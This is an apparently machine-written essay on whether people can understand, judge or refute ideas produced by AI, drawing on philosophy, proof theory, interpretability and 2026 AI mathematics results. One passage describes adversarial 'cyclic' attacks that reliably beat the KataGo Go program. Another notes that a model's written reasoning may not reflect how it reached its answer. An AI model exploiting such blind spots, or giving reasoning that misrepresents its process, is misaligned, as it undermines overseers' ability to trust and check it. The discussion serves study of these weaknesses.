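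Chomsky draws a more pessimistic lesson from the history of physics. Newton and the leading physicists of his day thought it absurd that one body could pull on another across empty space. He argues that later scientists got used to the absurdity without finding the missing mechanism, and lowered their goal from understanding the world to understanding theories about it. Chomsky is probably right that familiarity can be mistaken for understanding. But a physicist can explain the planets' orbits with Newton's law, use it to send a probe to Mars, and say that it is slightly wrong for Mercury. She grasps the theory, even if she can't picture how gravity acts across empty space.

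Boudry and colleagues also object that the pessimists consider only a single, unaided brain. People cannot see ultraviolet light, but they have instruments that detect it. Writing extends memory, and mathematics lets scientists model a climate that nobody could hold in their head. People can also understand more by working together. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of how the Higgs boson particle was discovered, but the many physicists who collaborated on it do between them. This is a good answer to grade two, where the problem is size. It is less convincing for grade three, because a hundred people may each understand one part of an argument without any of them seeing why the whole argument works.

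To show how easy it is to underestimate such aids, Boudry and colleagues imagine alien scientists visiting the Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens note that human brains evolved among slow, medium-sized objects, and report that humans will never understand curved space-time. They would have been wrong, although human brains have hardly changed since. Boudry and colleagues therefore put the burden of proof on the pessimists, who would have to show that no combination of tools, including ones not yet invented, could ever help.

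Nobody could meet that demand, so failing to meet it is weak evidence that closure is false. The historical record is also a biased sample, because a list of ideas people once found baffling and later understood leaves out any they never managed to think of. Boudry and colleagues do not claim to have ruled closure out. They expect that any limit to science will be less like a wall than a swamp, in which each step takes more effort than the last. A machine with more speed and memory could keep going after people had decided that the next step was not worth the effort. Its ideas would then be out of human reach in practice, even though no particular one was closed to us.

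### Could anyone recognise such an idea?

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that anyone could make sense of a completely alien set of concepts. He treated two people as sharing a set of concepts if their languages can be translated into each other, so a completely alien set would need a language that nobody could translate into ours. But to treat a noise as a statement, a listener has to credit the speaker with detailed beliefs and intentions, and she can hardly do that without translating what he says. If every attempt at translation fails, she has as much reason to think the noise is not language as to think it expresses alien concepts.

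Davidson questions whether we could identify a language we cannot translate through a chain of translations. In his example, Saturnian can be translated into English and Plutonian into Saturnian, but Plutonian cannot be translated into English. Our only evidence that a Saturnian was translating Plutonian would be his statement that he was, as we had translated it, and we might reasonably start to doubt our translation.

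The same problem would arise if an AI system printed a page of symbols and reported that they expressed a profound concept with no human equivalent. Readers could not tell the page from nonsense by reading it, but they could test whether it was useful. If a second program given the page began to win chess positions it had always lost, and shuffled versions of the page did not help, then the page would contain something useful about chess, whether or not anyone could translate it. This test avoids the difficulty facing Davidson's listener, who has only the speaker's behaviour to interpret, because the result of a chess game does not depend on interpretation.

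The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual schemes* summarises Davidson's conclusion as the claim that no one could be in a position to judge that others had radically different concepts. McGinn would reply that concepts can exist even if we can't recognise them. He compares people who study consciousness to five-year-olds trying to understand relativity. The children's failure to translate the theory would not make it meaningless. Davidson's argument is strongest against the possibility of a mind that shares nothing with us. It is weaker when applied to a language model that uses thousands of ordinary concepts correctly and perhaps a few that nobody can identify.

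No one can produce an example of an idea that humans could never grasp. If someone explains an idea well enough for her audience to see that it is true, she has shown that people can grasp it. She can refer to an idea she doesn't understand only by a description, such as "whatever property of the brain explains consciousness", and that may turn out to be something closed to us or something that someone will soon explain. People can tell that rats cannot grasp prime numbers because people understand primes themselves and can watch the rats fail, but nobody is in that position with respect to people. Chomsky thinks that experiments might still help people find some of their own limits, but repeated failure to learn a concept would look the same whether it was impossible for us or only very hard. Grade four is therefore possible, but there is no confirmed case of it.

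### Proofs too long for anyone

Mathematicians can prove that some true statements are out of reach because of the length of their proofs. Take a system of axioms and rules S, and a stronger system T that proves everything S does and something more. Both must be consistent, contain basic arithmetic and have proofs that a program can check. Write L(S, φ) for the number of symbols in the shortest proof of the statement φ in S. The speed-up theorem, which Kurt Gödel announced in 1936, is that for every computable function f there is a statement φ, provable in both systems, for which

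L(S, φ) > f(L(T, φ)).

A computable function is one that a program can calculate, so f can grow as fast as any function a program can calculate. For example, if f(n) is 2^n, some statement has a proof of n symbols in T but no proof of 2^n symbols or fewer in S.

The proof starts with a statement σ that T proves and S does not. For any statement ψ, T can prove "σ or ψ" because it proves σ, and a program can find the length, n, of T's shortest proof of "σ or ψ". Suppose some computable f limited the difference between the systems, so that whenever S also proves such a statement, it has a proof of at most f(n) symbols. The program could then find out whether S proves "σ or ψ" by checking every possible proof up to that length. But S proves "σ or ψ" exactly when S with the extra axiom "not σ" proves ψ. The program could therefore decide, for every ψ, whether that enlarged system proves it. Mathematicians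 showed in the 1930s that no program can do this for a consistent system that contains arithmetic, so no such f exists.

*Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) includes a computer-checked proof of a version by Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski, in which the stronger system is the weaker one plus one statement. It measures proofs by their code numbers instead of by how many symbols they contain.

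The statement "Peano arithmetic has no proof of this statement with fewer than a googolplex symbols" refers to its own proofs. Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and a googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros. If the statement had a proof that short, it would be false, and one could prove it false from the axioms by checking that proof. The axioms would then prove both the statement and its opposite, so if they are consistent, the statement is true. One can also prove the statement from the axioms by checking that no string of fewer than a googolplex symbols is a proof of it, but this takes more symbols than there are atoms in the observable universe.

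The statement is out of reach for anyone who uses only Peano arithmetic, but the argument in the paragraph above proves it by adding only the assumption that the system is consistent. Once people accept that assumption, the statement moves from grade two to grade one. This example is artificial, but the logician Harvey Friedman found more natural ones. One is a statement about sequences of trees (branching diagrams) that has a short proof in a stronger system. The number of symbols in its shortest proof in Peano arithmetic is at least the value of a tower of about a thousand 2s, each the exponent of the one below.

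The theorem therefore supports both sides of the argument about human limits. Under our present axioms, some truths have no proof that people could read, but a new idea may make some of those truths easy to prove. Not every new idea does this. *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* reports that some proofs in a minimal system for calculating with whole numbers become enormously shorter when a stronger form of induction is added. Induction proves something for every number by passing from each one to the next. Moving on from there to certain richer systems hardly shortens the proofs any further.

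New axioms also have to be true. In an inconsistent system, every statement has a short proof, including the false ones. If a machine offered a ten-line proof of a famous conjecture from a new axiom, the proof might be easy to check, and the risk of accepting something false would lie entirely in the axiom. Most mathematicians are happy to assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but they would want reasons before adding a less familiar axiom.

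Whatever axioms we choose, some theorems that are short enough to read will have only proofs that are too long to read. If a computable function of a theorem's length set a limit on the length of its shortest proof, a program could decide whether any statement is provable by trying every proof up to that limit, but no program can decide this. Some proofs are too long even for machines, since no computer will ever print a googolplex of symbols. For people who judge machines, the proofs that matter are those that a computer can finish and a person cannot, such as the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples.

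The argument from length does not support grade four. People can write down a formal system's axioms and follow its rules whatever the axioms mean. Suppose a machine had a concept no human could form, wrote axioms for it, and used them to prove an ordinary statement about whole numbers in two pages. A patient reader could confirm that each line followed from the ones before, but she would still not know why anyone should believe the axioms.

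## Whether knowing the underlying principles settles the question

A common reply to talk of ungraspable ideas is that there is nothing mysterious about the machines or the subjects they work on. People built the machines, and they know the rules of logic and arithmetic. This reply contains two arguments. One starts from the machine:

1. People know how the machine works, because they designed it and chose what it learned from.
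2. Its design and data, sometimes with random numbers added, determine everything it produces.
3. If people know what determines an output, the output holds nothing beyond their understanding.
4. So nothing the machine produces is beyond human understanding.

The other starts from the domain, meaning the subject that a claim is about:

1. People know the principles of logic, arithmetic and physics.
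2. Those principles determine whether a claim in these subjects is right.
3. Anyone who knows the principles that settle a question can settle it.
4. So people can judge any claim that a machine makes in these subjects.

Both arguments depend on their third premise, that anyone who knows what determines a result can reach or understand it. People have disputed this since the first designs for a computer.

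### From Lovelace to Turing

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. She wanted to discourage exaggerated ideas about its powers and wrote that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

Lovelace accepted that the engine could tell people something new. She pointed out that it could evaluate a formula nobody had yet worked out, and gave the moon's motion as an example. Astronomers had published several calculations of the roughly 295 numbers that describe this motion. They disagreed about whether fourteen of the numbers were positive or negative, and only 101 of the others matched exactly. The astronomers knew the principles but still needed something that could apply them without mistakes.

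A century later the physicist Douglas Hartree used her words to argue against the phrase "electronic brain". *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) describes how his campaign, which began with a letter to the *Times* in 1946, prompted the mathematician Alan Turing to answer what he called "Lady Lovelace's objection". Hartree had added that a future machine might learn, and Turing (1950) agreed.

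Turing answered the complaint that a machine can never do anything really new by saying that nobody can be certain his own original work did not grow from what his teachers taught him. He answered the complaint that a machine can never take us by surprise by saying that machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated in a hurry. Surprise is weak evidence of originality, since people can also be surprised because of their own mistakes. Turing's better point was that the objection wrongly assumes that a mind presented with a fact sees all its consequences at once. He mentions the problem of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. That condition determines the answer, but most people have to search to find 81.

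In 2001, Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci tried to make the idea of surprise precise with the Lovelace Test. Under this test, a machine originates an output if it can repeat the process that produced the output and its designer, with all her knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the machine did so. *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (2014) reports the objection that no machine could pass, because anyone able to build the machine could also explain the output, given enough time. That is probably true if tracing every step counts as an explanation. But the objection, like Deutsch's argument that a brain can run any program, does not help someone who has to judge the output soon.

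### Wiener and Samuel

Time was also the main issue when two pioneers of computing disagreed in the journal *Science*. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected the popular belief that nothing comes out of a machine unless someone has put it in. His evidence was a type of checkers program that judged each possible move by adding up quantities such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, each multiplied by a weight. Between games, it reviewed its record and changed the weights to fit the games it had won. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer.

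Norbert Wiener conceded that people can probably understand the elements of any machine's behaviour "sooner or later", but he worried that they might understand them too late, like a driver who sees the wall only after the car has hit it. He therefore accepted much of the argument from the machine, but if he is right about the delay, that argument is useless to anyone who has to decide whether to stop the machine while it is running.

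Arthur Samuel replied that September that, apart from malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in", and that any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's or follow from them (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). His own work makes the first claim hard to accept. The checkers program he wrote at IBM learned from its wins and losses, and according to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*, it began beating him quite early. He could have played the winning moves himself if he had put them into the program.

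Samuel was mainly denying that machines have a will. In comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) still endorsed Wiener's 1952 view that the dangers of machines come from human stupidity and not from any independent purpose. He may have been right, but a machine with no purposes of its own can still find a move that its programmer did not foresee and cannot explain, so Wiener had the better argument about understanding. The logician Hao Wang took a similar view in the same year. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes his hope that machines following paths laid out by people would yield surprising results, which he called "buying originality with plodding".

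### Predicting the next word

A language model produces text by predicting the next word. The argument from the machine is now usually that a model can therefore only repeat or blend what people have written. But prediction describes the form of the output and leaves open what it takes to predict well. Few documents, if any, contain the text "4,817 × 263 =", so the only reliable way to predict what follows is to multiply, which gives 1,266,871.

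People did not write all of the training data either. In Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *When the Stochastic Parrot Spoke for Itself… and Flew Away*, the computer scientist Sanjeev Arora says that current models are trained in several stages and that AI systems are believed to generate much of the training material. Reinforcement learning also rewards an answer for passing a check, whether or not anyone has written anything like it.

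A more careful version of the claim is that networks interpolate. Someone who knows the temperature at noon and at two o'clock can estimate it at one o'clock by interpolating, but the same method gives poor results for midnight. Budd and Scarfe (2026) give the longest recent defence of this view in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*. They point out that networks often fail just outside the range of their training. In one well-known experiment, a network classified a photograph of a panda as a gibbon with high confidence after a change too slight for people to see. Budd and Scarfe attribute much of the recent progress to constraints that people add from outside, such as programs that check the answers, and conclude that the understanding comes from outside too.

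Budd and Scarfe are right that outside checks matter, since FunSearch would have achieved little without its evaluator. But the evaluator only scored constructions, and the search had to find them. Mathematicians also rely on outside constraints, because the rules of logic rule out their bad proofs, but nobody credits the rules for the good ones.

In *Increasing the Span of the Set of Ideas* (2024), Jeffrey Heninger tries to say exactly what neural networks cannot do. The span of a set of ideas is everything that people could make by recombining the ideas or parts of them. Heninger claims that people can add ideas that enlarge the span, while neural networks can only produce ideas already within it. He points to deaf children in Nicaragua, who had no shared language when a school first brought them together in 1977. By 1986 a few hundred of them had created a sign language with its own grammar,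 far too quickly to have found it by trying combinations of gestures. He also makes testable predictions. For example, he would be surprised if a model trained only to prove theorems in Euclid's geometry invented hyperbolic geometry, in which a line can have many parallels through the same point.

It is hard to decide what counts as a part. Strong chess programs advance the pawn at the edge of the board more often than grandmasters used to, and grandmasters have since copied them. Heninger classes this as a recombination of moves that the programs found by searching, not a new strategic idea. But every chess strategy is a combination of moves, just as every book is a combination of letters. If the parts are that small, being restricted to combinations of them is hardly a limit. If the parts are whole strategies, AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample, because it started with none. Heninger sees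 the problem and replies that some sets are too large to search, but this changes the claim from what a network can produce in principle to how much a search can cover.

Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) take a milder view in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*. They think that machines explore possibilities that existing knowledge already makes available, while people create new kinds of possibility, although they think most published research also explores available possibilities. Similarly, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* observes that AI systems had recombined mathematical ideas in novel ways but had not built a substantial new theory to solve a problem.

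In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function closely connected with the prime numbers. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for writing formal proofs, according to Aaronson (2026) in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. His title mocks a dismissive 2021 term for language models that many readers took literally. Nobody had found a proof before, so the training data could not have contained one. A model that "only predicts the next word" is therefore not limited to results that people already have.

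It is harder to say whether the proof refutes the milder view that the models have never built a new framework. In *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Landymore (2026) reports that two organisations responsible for Lean and its library declared full confidence in the proof, but that it is almost unreadable and Alpöge released no paper to explain it. Until mathematicians have read it, they cannot tell whether it recombines known methods on an enormous scale or contains a new theory.

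Less than a week after the announcement, a colleague told the mathematician Olle Häggström that AI is incapable of genuine creativity because it has never come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) calls this moving the goalposts. Posing a good question may well be a different ability from answering one, and researchers can test for it. But the colleague's remark only reports what AI has not done yet, whereas the argument from the machine requires a limit that follows from how language models work.

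### Rules and their consequences

The rules of chess fit on a page and determine which moves win, but knowing them is not enough to find the best move. A typical position offers about thirty legal moves, so ten moves by each side can be played in roughly 30^20, or 3.5 × 10^29, ways. A computer that examined a billion of these every second would need about eleven trillion years. Noughts and crosses differs from chess mostly in size. Wiener contrasted the two games, noting that in noughts and crosses a player can consider every possibility and so work out the best move from the rules.

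Knowing the rules can establish limits, but only if someone works the limits out. A knight in chess always moves to a square of the opposite color, so it can never return to its starting square in an odd number of moves. Anyone can verify this without playing a game. The argument from the machine would have succeeded if someone had proved in the same way that a system trained on text cannot find new theorems. Nobody did, and the events of 2026 show that no such proof was possible.

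The rule for training a network is even shorter than the rules of chess. For each of the network's numbers, w, the training program repeatedly makes the replacement

w → w − η × ∂L/∂w.

L measures how badly the network did on the latest examples, ∂L/∂w is how fast L rises as w increases, and η sets the size of the step. The program therefore lowers a number if raising it would have made the result worse, and raises it if that would have made the result better. The rule contains nothing about grammar, prime numbers or Paris. A network learns about such things because numbers that reflect them give better predictions, but the rule does not show which numbers those will be. Creative Computing (1977) made the same point about the learning programs of its day, saying that being able to write down how a program should adapt does not mean a programmer can comprehend what it will be doing after millions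 of operations.

Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it, but might still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent.

### Reading what a network has learned

Turing set up a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict from its answers how it would respond to a number they had not tried. Researchers who study language models have an advantage over the people Turing challenged, because they can inspect every number inside the model. Those who work in interpretability try to find out what those numbers do.

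They have had successes, several of which Pierucci and colleagues review. As a model processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. In one study, researchers found a pattern in the activations associated with refusing a request. Removing it made the model refuse much less often, and adding it made the model refuse more. In another study, researchers found that models arrange the days of the week in a circle and use the circle for calculations such as finding the day four days after Saturday, much as a person might count round a clock face. In cases like these, researchers can say what a part of the model represents and have evidence that the model uses it.

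Networks are hard to read partly because they can store more concepts than they have places to put them, by letting the patterns overlap. Sparse autoencoders are programs meant to separate these overlapping patterns into simpler features that a person can recognise. Another method translates a pattern of activations into ordinary language, then tries to rebuild the pattern from that description alone. A poor reconstruction shows that information was lost along the way, but the missing part might be a concept without a name or only detail that the description left out. A third method looks for patterns that make particular words more likely later in the text. These patterns make up only part of the model's activity, and much of the remainder has no such direct connection to anything the model might write.

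The successes are a poor guide to how much of a model people can read, because most of the methods begin with a human concept. A researcher looking for politeness, for example, collects polite and rude sentences and searches for a difference between them, so she can find only concepts she already has.

Pierucci and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect unreadable concepts. There are only as many finite descriptions as there are whole numbers, but an idealised network with infinitely many possible states has more properties than there are whole numbers, so most of them have no finite description. This is correct but shows little, because the same is true of a thermometer if temperature varies continuously. Any property that a real model uses has a finite description, which the model's own numbers provide. That description may be billions of digits long and match nothing a person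 could recognise, but the mathematical argument does not show that this ever happens.

The reasoning that many models write out before they answer may look like an account of how they reached the answer without being one, so reading it may not solve the problem. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study in which removing half of the written steps barely affected a model's performance.

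### Knowing the principles of a subject

The argument from the domain has an advantage over the argument from the machine because it does not require anyone to know what happens inside the network. If a machine claims that 91 is prime, people can tell that the claim is wrong because 7 times 13 is 91. The principles of arithmetic set the same standard of correctness for people and machines, however intelligent the machine is.

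But people can have a standard and still be unable to apply it. Someone testing whether 8,051 is prime by dividing it by each prime in order must try 23 of them before finding that 83 divides it. If a machine supplies the factors, 83 and 97, one multiplication is enough to check them. For numbers hundreds of digits long, trying the primes in order is hopeless, but a computer can still multiply two proposed factors instantly. So how well people can judge a claim depends partly on what supporting information comes with it. Turing noted that the rules of a logical system allow many steps at each stage, and that a brilliant reasoner chooses among them better than a "footling" one, though both may reason soundly. People who know the rules can therefore check steps they would never have thought of taking.

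Even in these subjects, the second premise needs qualifying. Any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic that a program can list leaves some statements that can be neither proved nor disproved from those axioms. The principles of physics are less secure than those of arithmetic because they rest on observation. A nineteenth-century physicist who rejected every claim that conflicted with Newton's law of gravity would have rejected the correct account of Mercury's orbit.

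The argument is much weaker where people disagree about the principles. Wiener observed that war and business have no complete theory, and that successful commanders relied on their knowledge of particular opponents. Nelson could be bold against the continental fleets because he knew how inexperienced they were, whereas a strategy designed for a perfect enemy would have committed him to a long, indecisive campaign. A machine's plan for such a battle might look reckless but be right, and no general principle of strategy would show whether it was. People may also disagree about what counts as success. Wiener warned that a machine trained on war games could win on points while sacrificing everything its country cared about, including the country's survival.

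In ethics, people can understand every step of an argument and still have no agreed way to judge it. Suppose a machine recommends that a hospital treat younger patients first, because this saves more years of life. A doctor who wants to maximise total benefit may accept the recommendation, while a colleague who thinks every patient has an equal claim rejects it, though both understand it fully. People also test moral principles against their judgements about particular cases, so someone who finds a conclusion monstrous may reasonably give up one of the premises. Her judgement about the case may be wrong, but she can't check it by calculation. Other philosophical disputes are often similar. Deutsch and McGinn can state each other's arguments about the limits of the human mind, but they have no agreed procedure for deciding who is right.

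### What a record of mistakes is good for

Knowing how a machine produces its output gives people some help in judging it. A mathematician writing in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* refuses to trust any proof from a language model without being able to verify it, because such a model fundamentally predicts text. A system trained to produce plausible text can write a false step as fluently as a true one, so its confident tone is weaker evidence of correctness than a careful colleague's, though this does not show that any particular proof is wrong.

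A model's training method suggests what kinds of mistakes to expect, and its past results show how often they occur. Suppose experts have checked two hundred of a model's answers to a certain kind of problem and found sixty wrong. A reader who then sees what looks like an ordinary mistake in another such answer has good reason to think it is one. The strength of that reason also depends on how often readers see mistakes where there are none, and a short calculation can combine the two rates.

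Telling a reader that an idea may be beyond her does not by itself defend a model's answer, because the model's defenders could say the same about every wrong answer it has ever given. The reply deserves more weight when the model has a strong record on similar problems and the reader's only complaint is that the answer looks strange. AlphaGo's shoulder hit against Lee Sedol was such a case, since the program had already beaten him once and the commentators could not say what was wrong with the move. But if the reader can point to a specific error, such as 7 × 13 = 93, the defenders have to explain it.

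## How an idea can be shown wrong by people who do not understand it

People can refute an idea they don't understand by finding a counterexample, a contradiction or a faulty step, by beating the idea in a contest, or by watching its predictions fail. For example, a reader who finds 7 × 13 = 93 in a machine's answer can reject that line without understanding the problem the machine was working on. People still have to understand something in each case, but usually much less than the whole idea.

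Being unable to follow an idea does not refute it. In November 2026 the astrophysicist Angela Collier mocked the machine-made proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a post written as if by a man with a 250,000-page AI proof that neither he nor anyone else can check. sunshowers (2026) objects in *When science communicators spread misinformation* that the joke works only if nobody can check the proof, whereas programs can. If the proof had existed only as 250,000 pages of ordinary prose, Collier would have had good reason to withhold belief, but not to call it wrong.

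### Counterexamples

Suppose an AI produces a forty-page argument, which nobody can follow, that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from zero up. The formula gives primes for every n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The claim is therefore wrong, and the argument must contain a mistake even if nobody ever finds it. A person can check this by knowing what a prime is and how to put a number into the formula, without knowing why the formula works forty times in a row or what made someone try 40.

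The philosopher Karl Popper built his account of science on the asymmetry in this example. Seeing white swans can never prove that all swans are white, because the next one may be black, but a single black swan proves the claim false. Popper concluded in the 1930s that scientists should try to refute their theories instead of collecting support for them. The asymmetry helps a judge who doesn't understand an idea, because she needs only one clear failure to reject a general claim. If she looks and finds none, the claim may still be wrong, as it would have been for someone who stopped at 39.

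Machines can find counterexamples too. The Jacobian conjecture held that if a function moves the points of a space according to polynomial formulas and can be undone near every point, it can be undone for the whole space. *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026), an essay against any use of AI in mathematics, recounts how the AI model Fable refuted the conjecture for three or more dimensions. To confirm a counterexample, a reader calculates one expression to see that the function can be undone near every point, then checks that it sends two different points to the same place. Weinreich says that this counterexample is easy to verify by hand, but that its origin is much harder to see. Mathematicians therefore had to give up a conjecture they understood well before they could explain the counterexample.

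Counterexamples make up a fair share of recent machine mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI published results on 372 unsolved problems, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 78 of the results as counterexamples. But a counterexample can only refute a claim about every case. If a machine claimed that there is an odd number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 equals 1 + 2 + 3, no list of odd numbers without this property would refute it.

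### Contradictions

In a 1638 book, Galileo attacked the old doctrine that heavier bodies fall faster. He imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one. According to the doctrine, the light stone should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster. Galileo could find this contradiction without knowing what makes stones fall.

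A contradiction shows that at least one assumption is wrong, but not which one. A defender of the old doctrine could have replied to Galileo that two stones tied together are still two bodies, and so given up a different assumption from the one he was attacking. The judge therefore has to understand the terms well enough to be sure they mean the same thing in both of the conflicting claims.

People can also look for contradictions by questioning a machine. Suppose a chess program gives White a 70 per cent chance of winning an ending with no pawns and no castling rights, but a 40 per cent chance when the same position is reflected from left to right. Under the rules, the two positions are equivalent, so at least one estimate is wrong. A beginner could spot this even if the program would beat her every time. She could not tell which estimate was wrong, and she would learn little from matching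 estimates, since a program that answered "50 per cent" to everything would also be consistent.

### A sign error in October

Checking a single step often takes less knowledge than following the argument it belongs to. For example, 10 − (4 − 3) is 9, but someone who forgets to change the sign of the 3 when removing the brackets gets 10 − 4 − 3, which is 3. A reader could catch this mistake in the middle of a proof about objects she had never heard of. In a research paper, the correct sign may depend on a convention from fifty pages earlier, so finding the mistake may take a specialist, but she doesn't need to know why the rest of the proof should work.

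An error of this sort affected three of the 722 manuscripts, all written by an internal model, that OpenAI posted on October 6, 2026. The company withdrew the three less than a day later. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Few people outside algebraic geometry could explain the phrase "Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds" in one of the withdrawn titles. But once someone has identified the error, a reader can reject all three proofs by checking that step and seeing that the other two manuscripts rely on it.

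This kind of dependence also affects other results in the release. Leech and colleagues describe a 62-page proof that no program can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof uses two other results from the same release, so a serious error in either would leave it incomplete, even if all 62 pages were otherwise correct.

The three withdrawals out of 722 reflect only serious errors that people had found within a day, so the true error rate may be higher than 0.4 per cent. Leech and colleagues also report repairs to 14 other manuscripts, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level. A repaired proof may still establish the original result, so a faulty step is a reason to reject the argument as it stands, but not necessarily its conclusion. OpenAI supplied a formal proof for 42 per cent of the results.

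### A human draft and its AI readers

Alessandro Masullo spent about twelve years on a proof of a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis. His 940-page draft became public sooner than he had planned, when Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted it on his blog on November 20, 2026, a few hours after Levent Alpöge announced his machine-made proof. Vakil stressed that Masullo had written the draft without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems, identified "with the assistance of different AI models" (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

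The Chinese news agency 财联社 reports in *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开* (2026) that the readers found a key calculation that appeared to be wrong and another inference that did not hold. The part that should have reached the final conclusion contained only placeholder text, with neither the statement nor the proof of the main theorem. Noticing that a proof is missing requires almost no mathematics. Checking the calculation requires more, but a person can check just the line that an AI model has flagged and skip the other 939 pages. The person still needs to check that line, because the model's error report is also a machine's claim. According to the news agency IANS (2026), Vakil said that Masullo would have to resolve the problems before anyone could accept the proof.

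Masullo's attempted proof of the Riemann hypothesis then received a more thorough examination. The hypothesis is that all the relevant zeros of a particular function, the points where it equals zero, lie on a single line. APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026) outlines Masullo's strategy. He started from a known formula that relates the prime numbers to these zeros. He then chose a way of measuring functions so coarse that only zeros inside a narrow strip around the line could contribute to the formula. If he could make the strip as narrow as he liked, all the relevant zeros would have to lie on the line.

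*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that about ninety people, working with AI coding agents, translated the draft into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. Some of these may be slips, such as a missing condition, that Masullo could correct without changing the argument. But they also showed that the whole proof depends on one step that is equivalent to the hypothesis, so the proof assumes its conclusion and doesn't establish it. Someone who follows the short chain from that step to the hypothesis can see the circularity even if she doesn't understand the strip.

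Masullo's conclusion may well be right despite the gaps in the draft. The day after Vakil's post, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge's proof of the original hypothesis is correct. Anyone who had inferred from those gaps that the hypothesis was false would have been wrong.

When the draft came out, Masullo said that it was not ready to circulate and that he knew it contained many errors. He had expected to spend about another year revising it, so it would be unfair to treat the case as a contest between a careless human and careful machines. It is better evidence that people with AI assistants could find specific faults within hours in an argument that would take an expert months to read. The argument was written by a human, though, and he could be asked what he meant.

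### Beating a superhuman Go program

Players can show that a plan is bad by defeating it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. In ordinary self-play, a program's opponents improve as it does. The attacking program instead played a fixed version of KataGo, so training rewarded it for exploiting that version's weaknesses. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It did not play Go well in general, and won by luring KataGo into serious blunders.

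The best-known attack is called cyclic because it involves a ring of stones. The attacker lets KataGo surround a group of the attacker's stones with a closed loop, then surrounds the loop from outside. KataGo treats the loop as safe until it is too late to save, and the attacker captures the whole loop. Human experts learned to carry out this attack without a computer's help and could use it to beat superhuman programs consistently. The attack also worked on other strong Go programs that the attacker had never played in training.

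To judge such a game, a person needs only to know the rules and see that the ring was captured, not to understand why the network rated the ring as safe. The defeat shows that KataGo misjudged that position and that people cannot rely on its judgement in every position. Its approval of move 37 may still be right, since a player with one bad blind spot may be excellent everywhere else.

Wang and colleagues found that the weakness persisted even after KataGo had trained against their attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tried three defences: training the program on positions that people had constructed to show the weakness, alternating between training new attackers and training the program to resist them, and giving the program a different kind of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood new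 attackers trained against the defended program. Most of the reliable new attacks were variants of the cyclic attack, so the defended programs had apparently learned to avoid particular rings without learning what makes a ring vulnerable.

A person can also win a contest without understanding the game. Weinreich describes how a novice can beat a chess grandmaster by playing two of them at once, White against one and Black against the other, and copying each one's moves against the other. She is certain to get either a win and a loss or two draws. If she wins a game, the result counts against the losing grandmaster's play, even though it shows nothing about her ability and Weinreich says nobody would find it meaningful.

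A contest can refute an idea only if its rules connect winning with being right. The rules of Go do this, because a good move is one that helps a player win. Medieval courts sometimes settled land disputes by having the parties or their champions fight, but the fight only showed who was better with a weapon, which was no evidence of who owned the land.

### Predictions that fail

Popper's asymmetry applies most directly to predictions. If a theory implies that something will happen and it does not happen, the theory is false. The person who makes this judgement has to understand what the theory predicts and how to observe the result, but she can leave the theory's reasoning unexamined. Unfortunately, a theory hardly ever implies a prediction by itself. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that scientists test a theory T together with other assumptions, such as A and B, about their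 instruments and the conditions of the experiment:

if T, A and B are all true, then P will happen.

If P does not happen, at least one of T, A and B is false, but logic does not show which. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued in 1951 that people can keep any belief, whatever they observe, if they change enough of their other beliefs.

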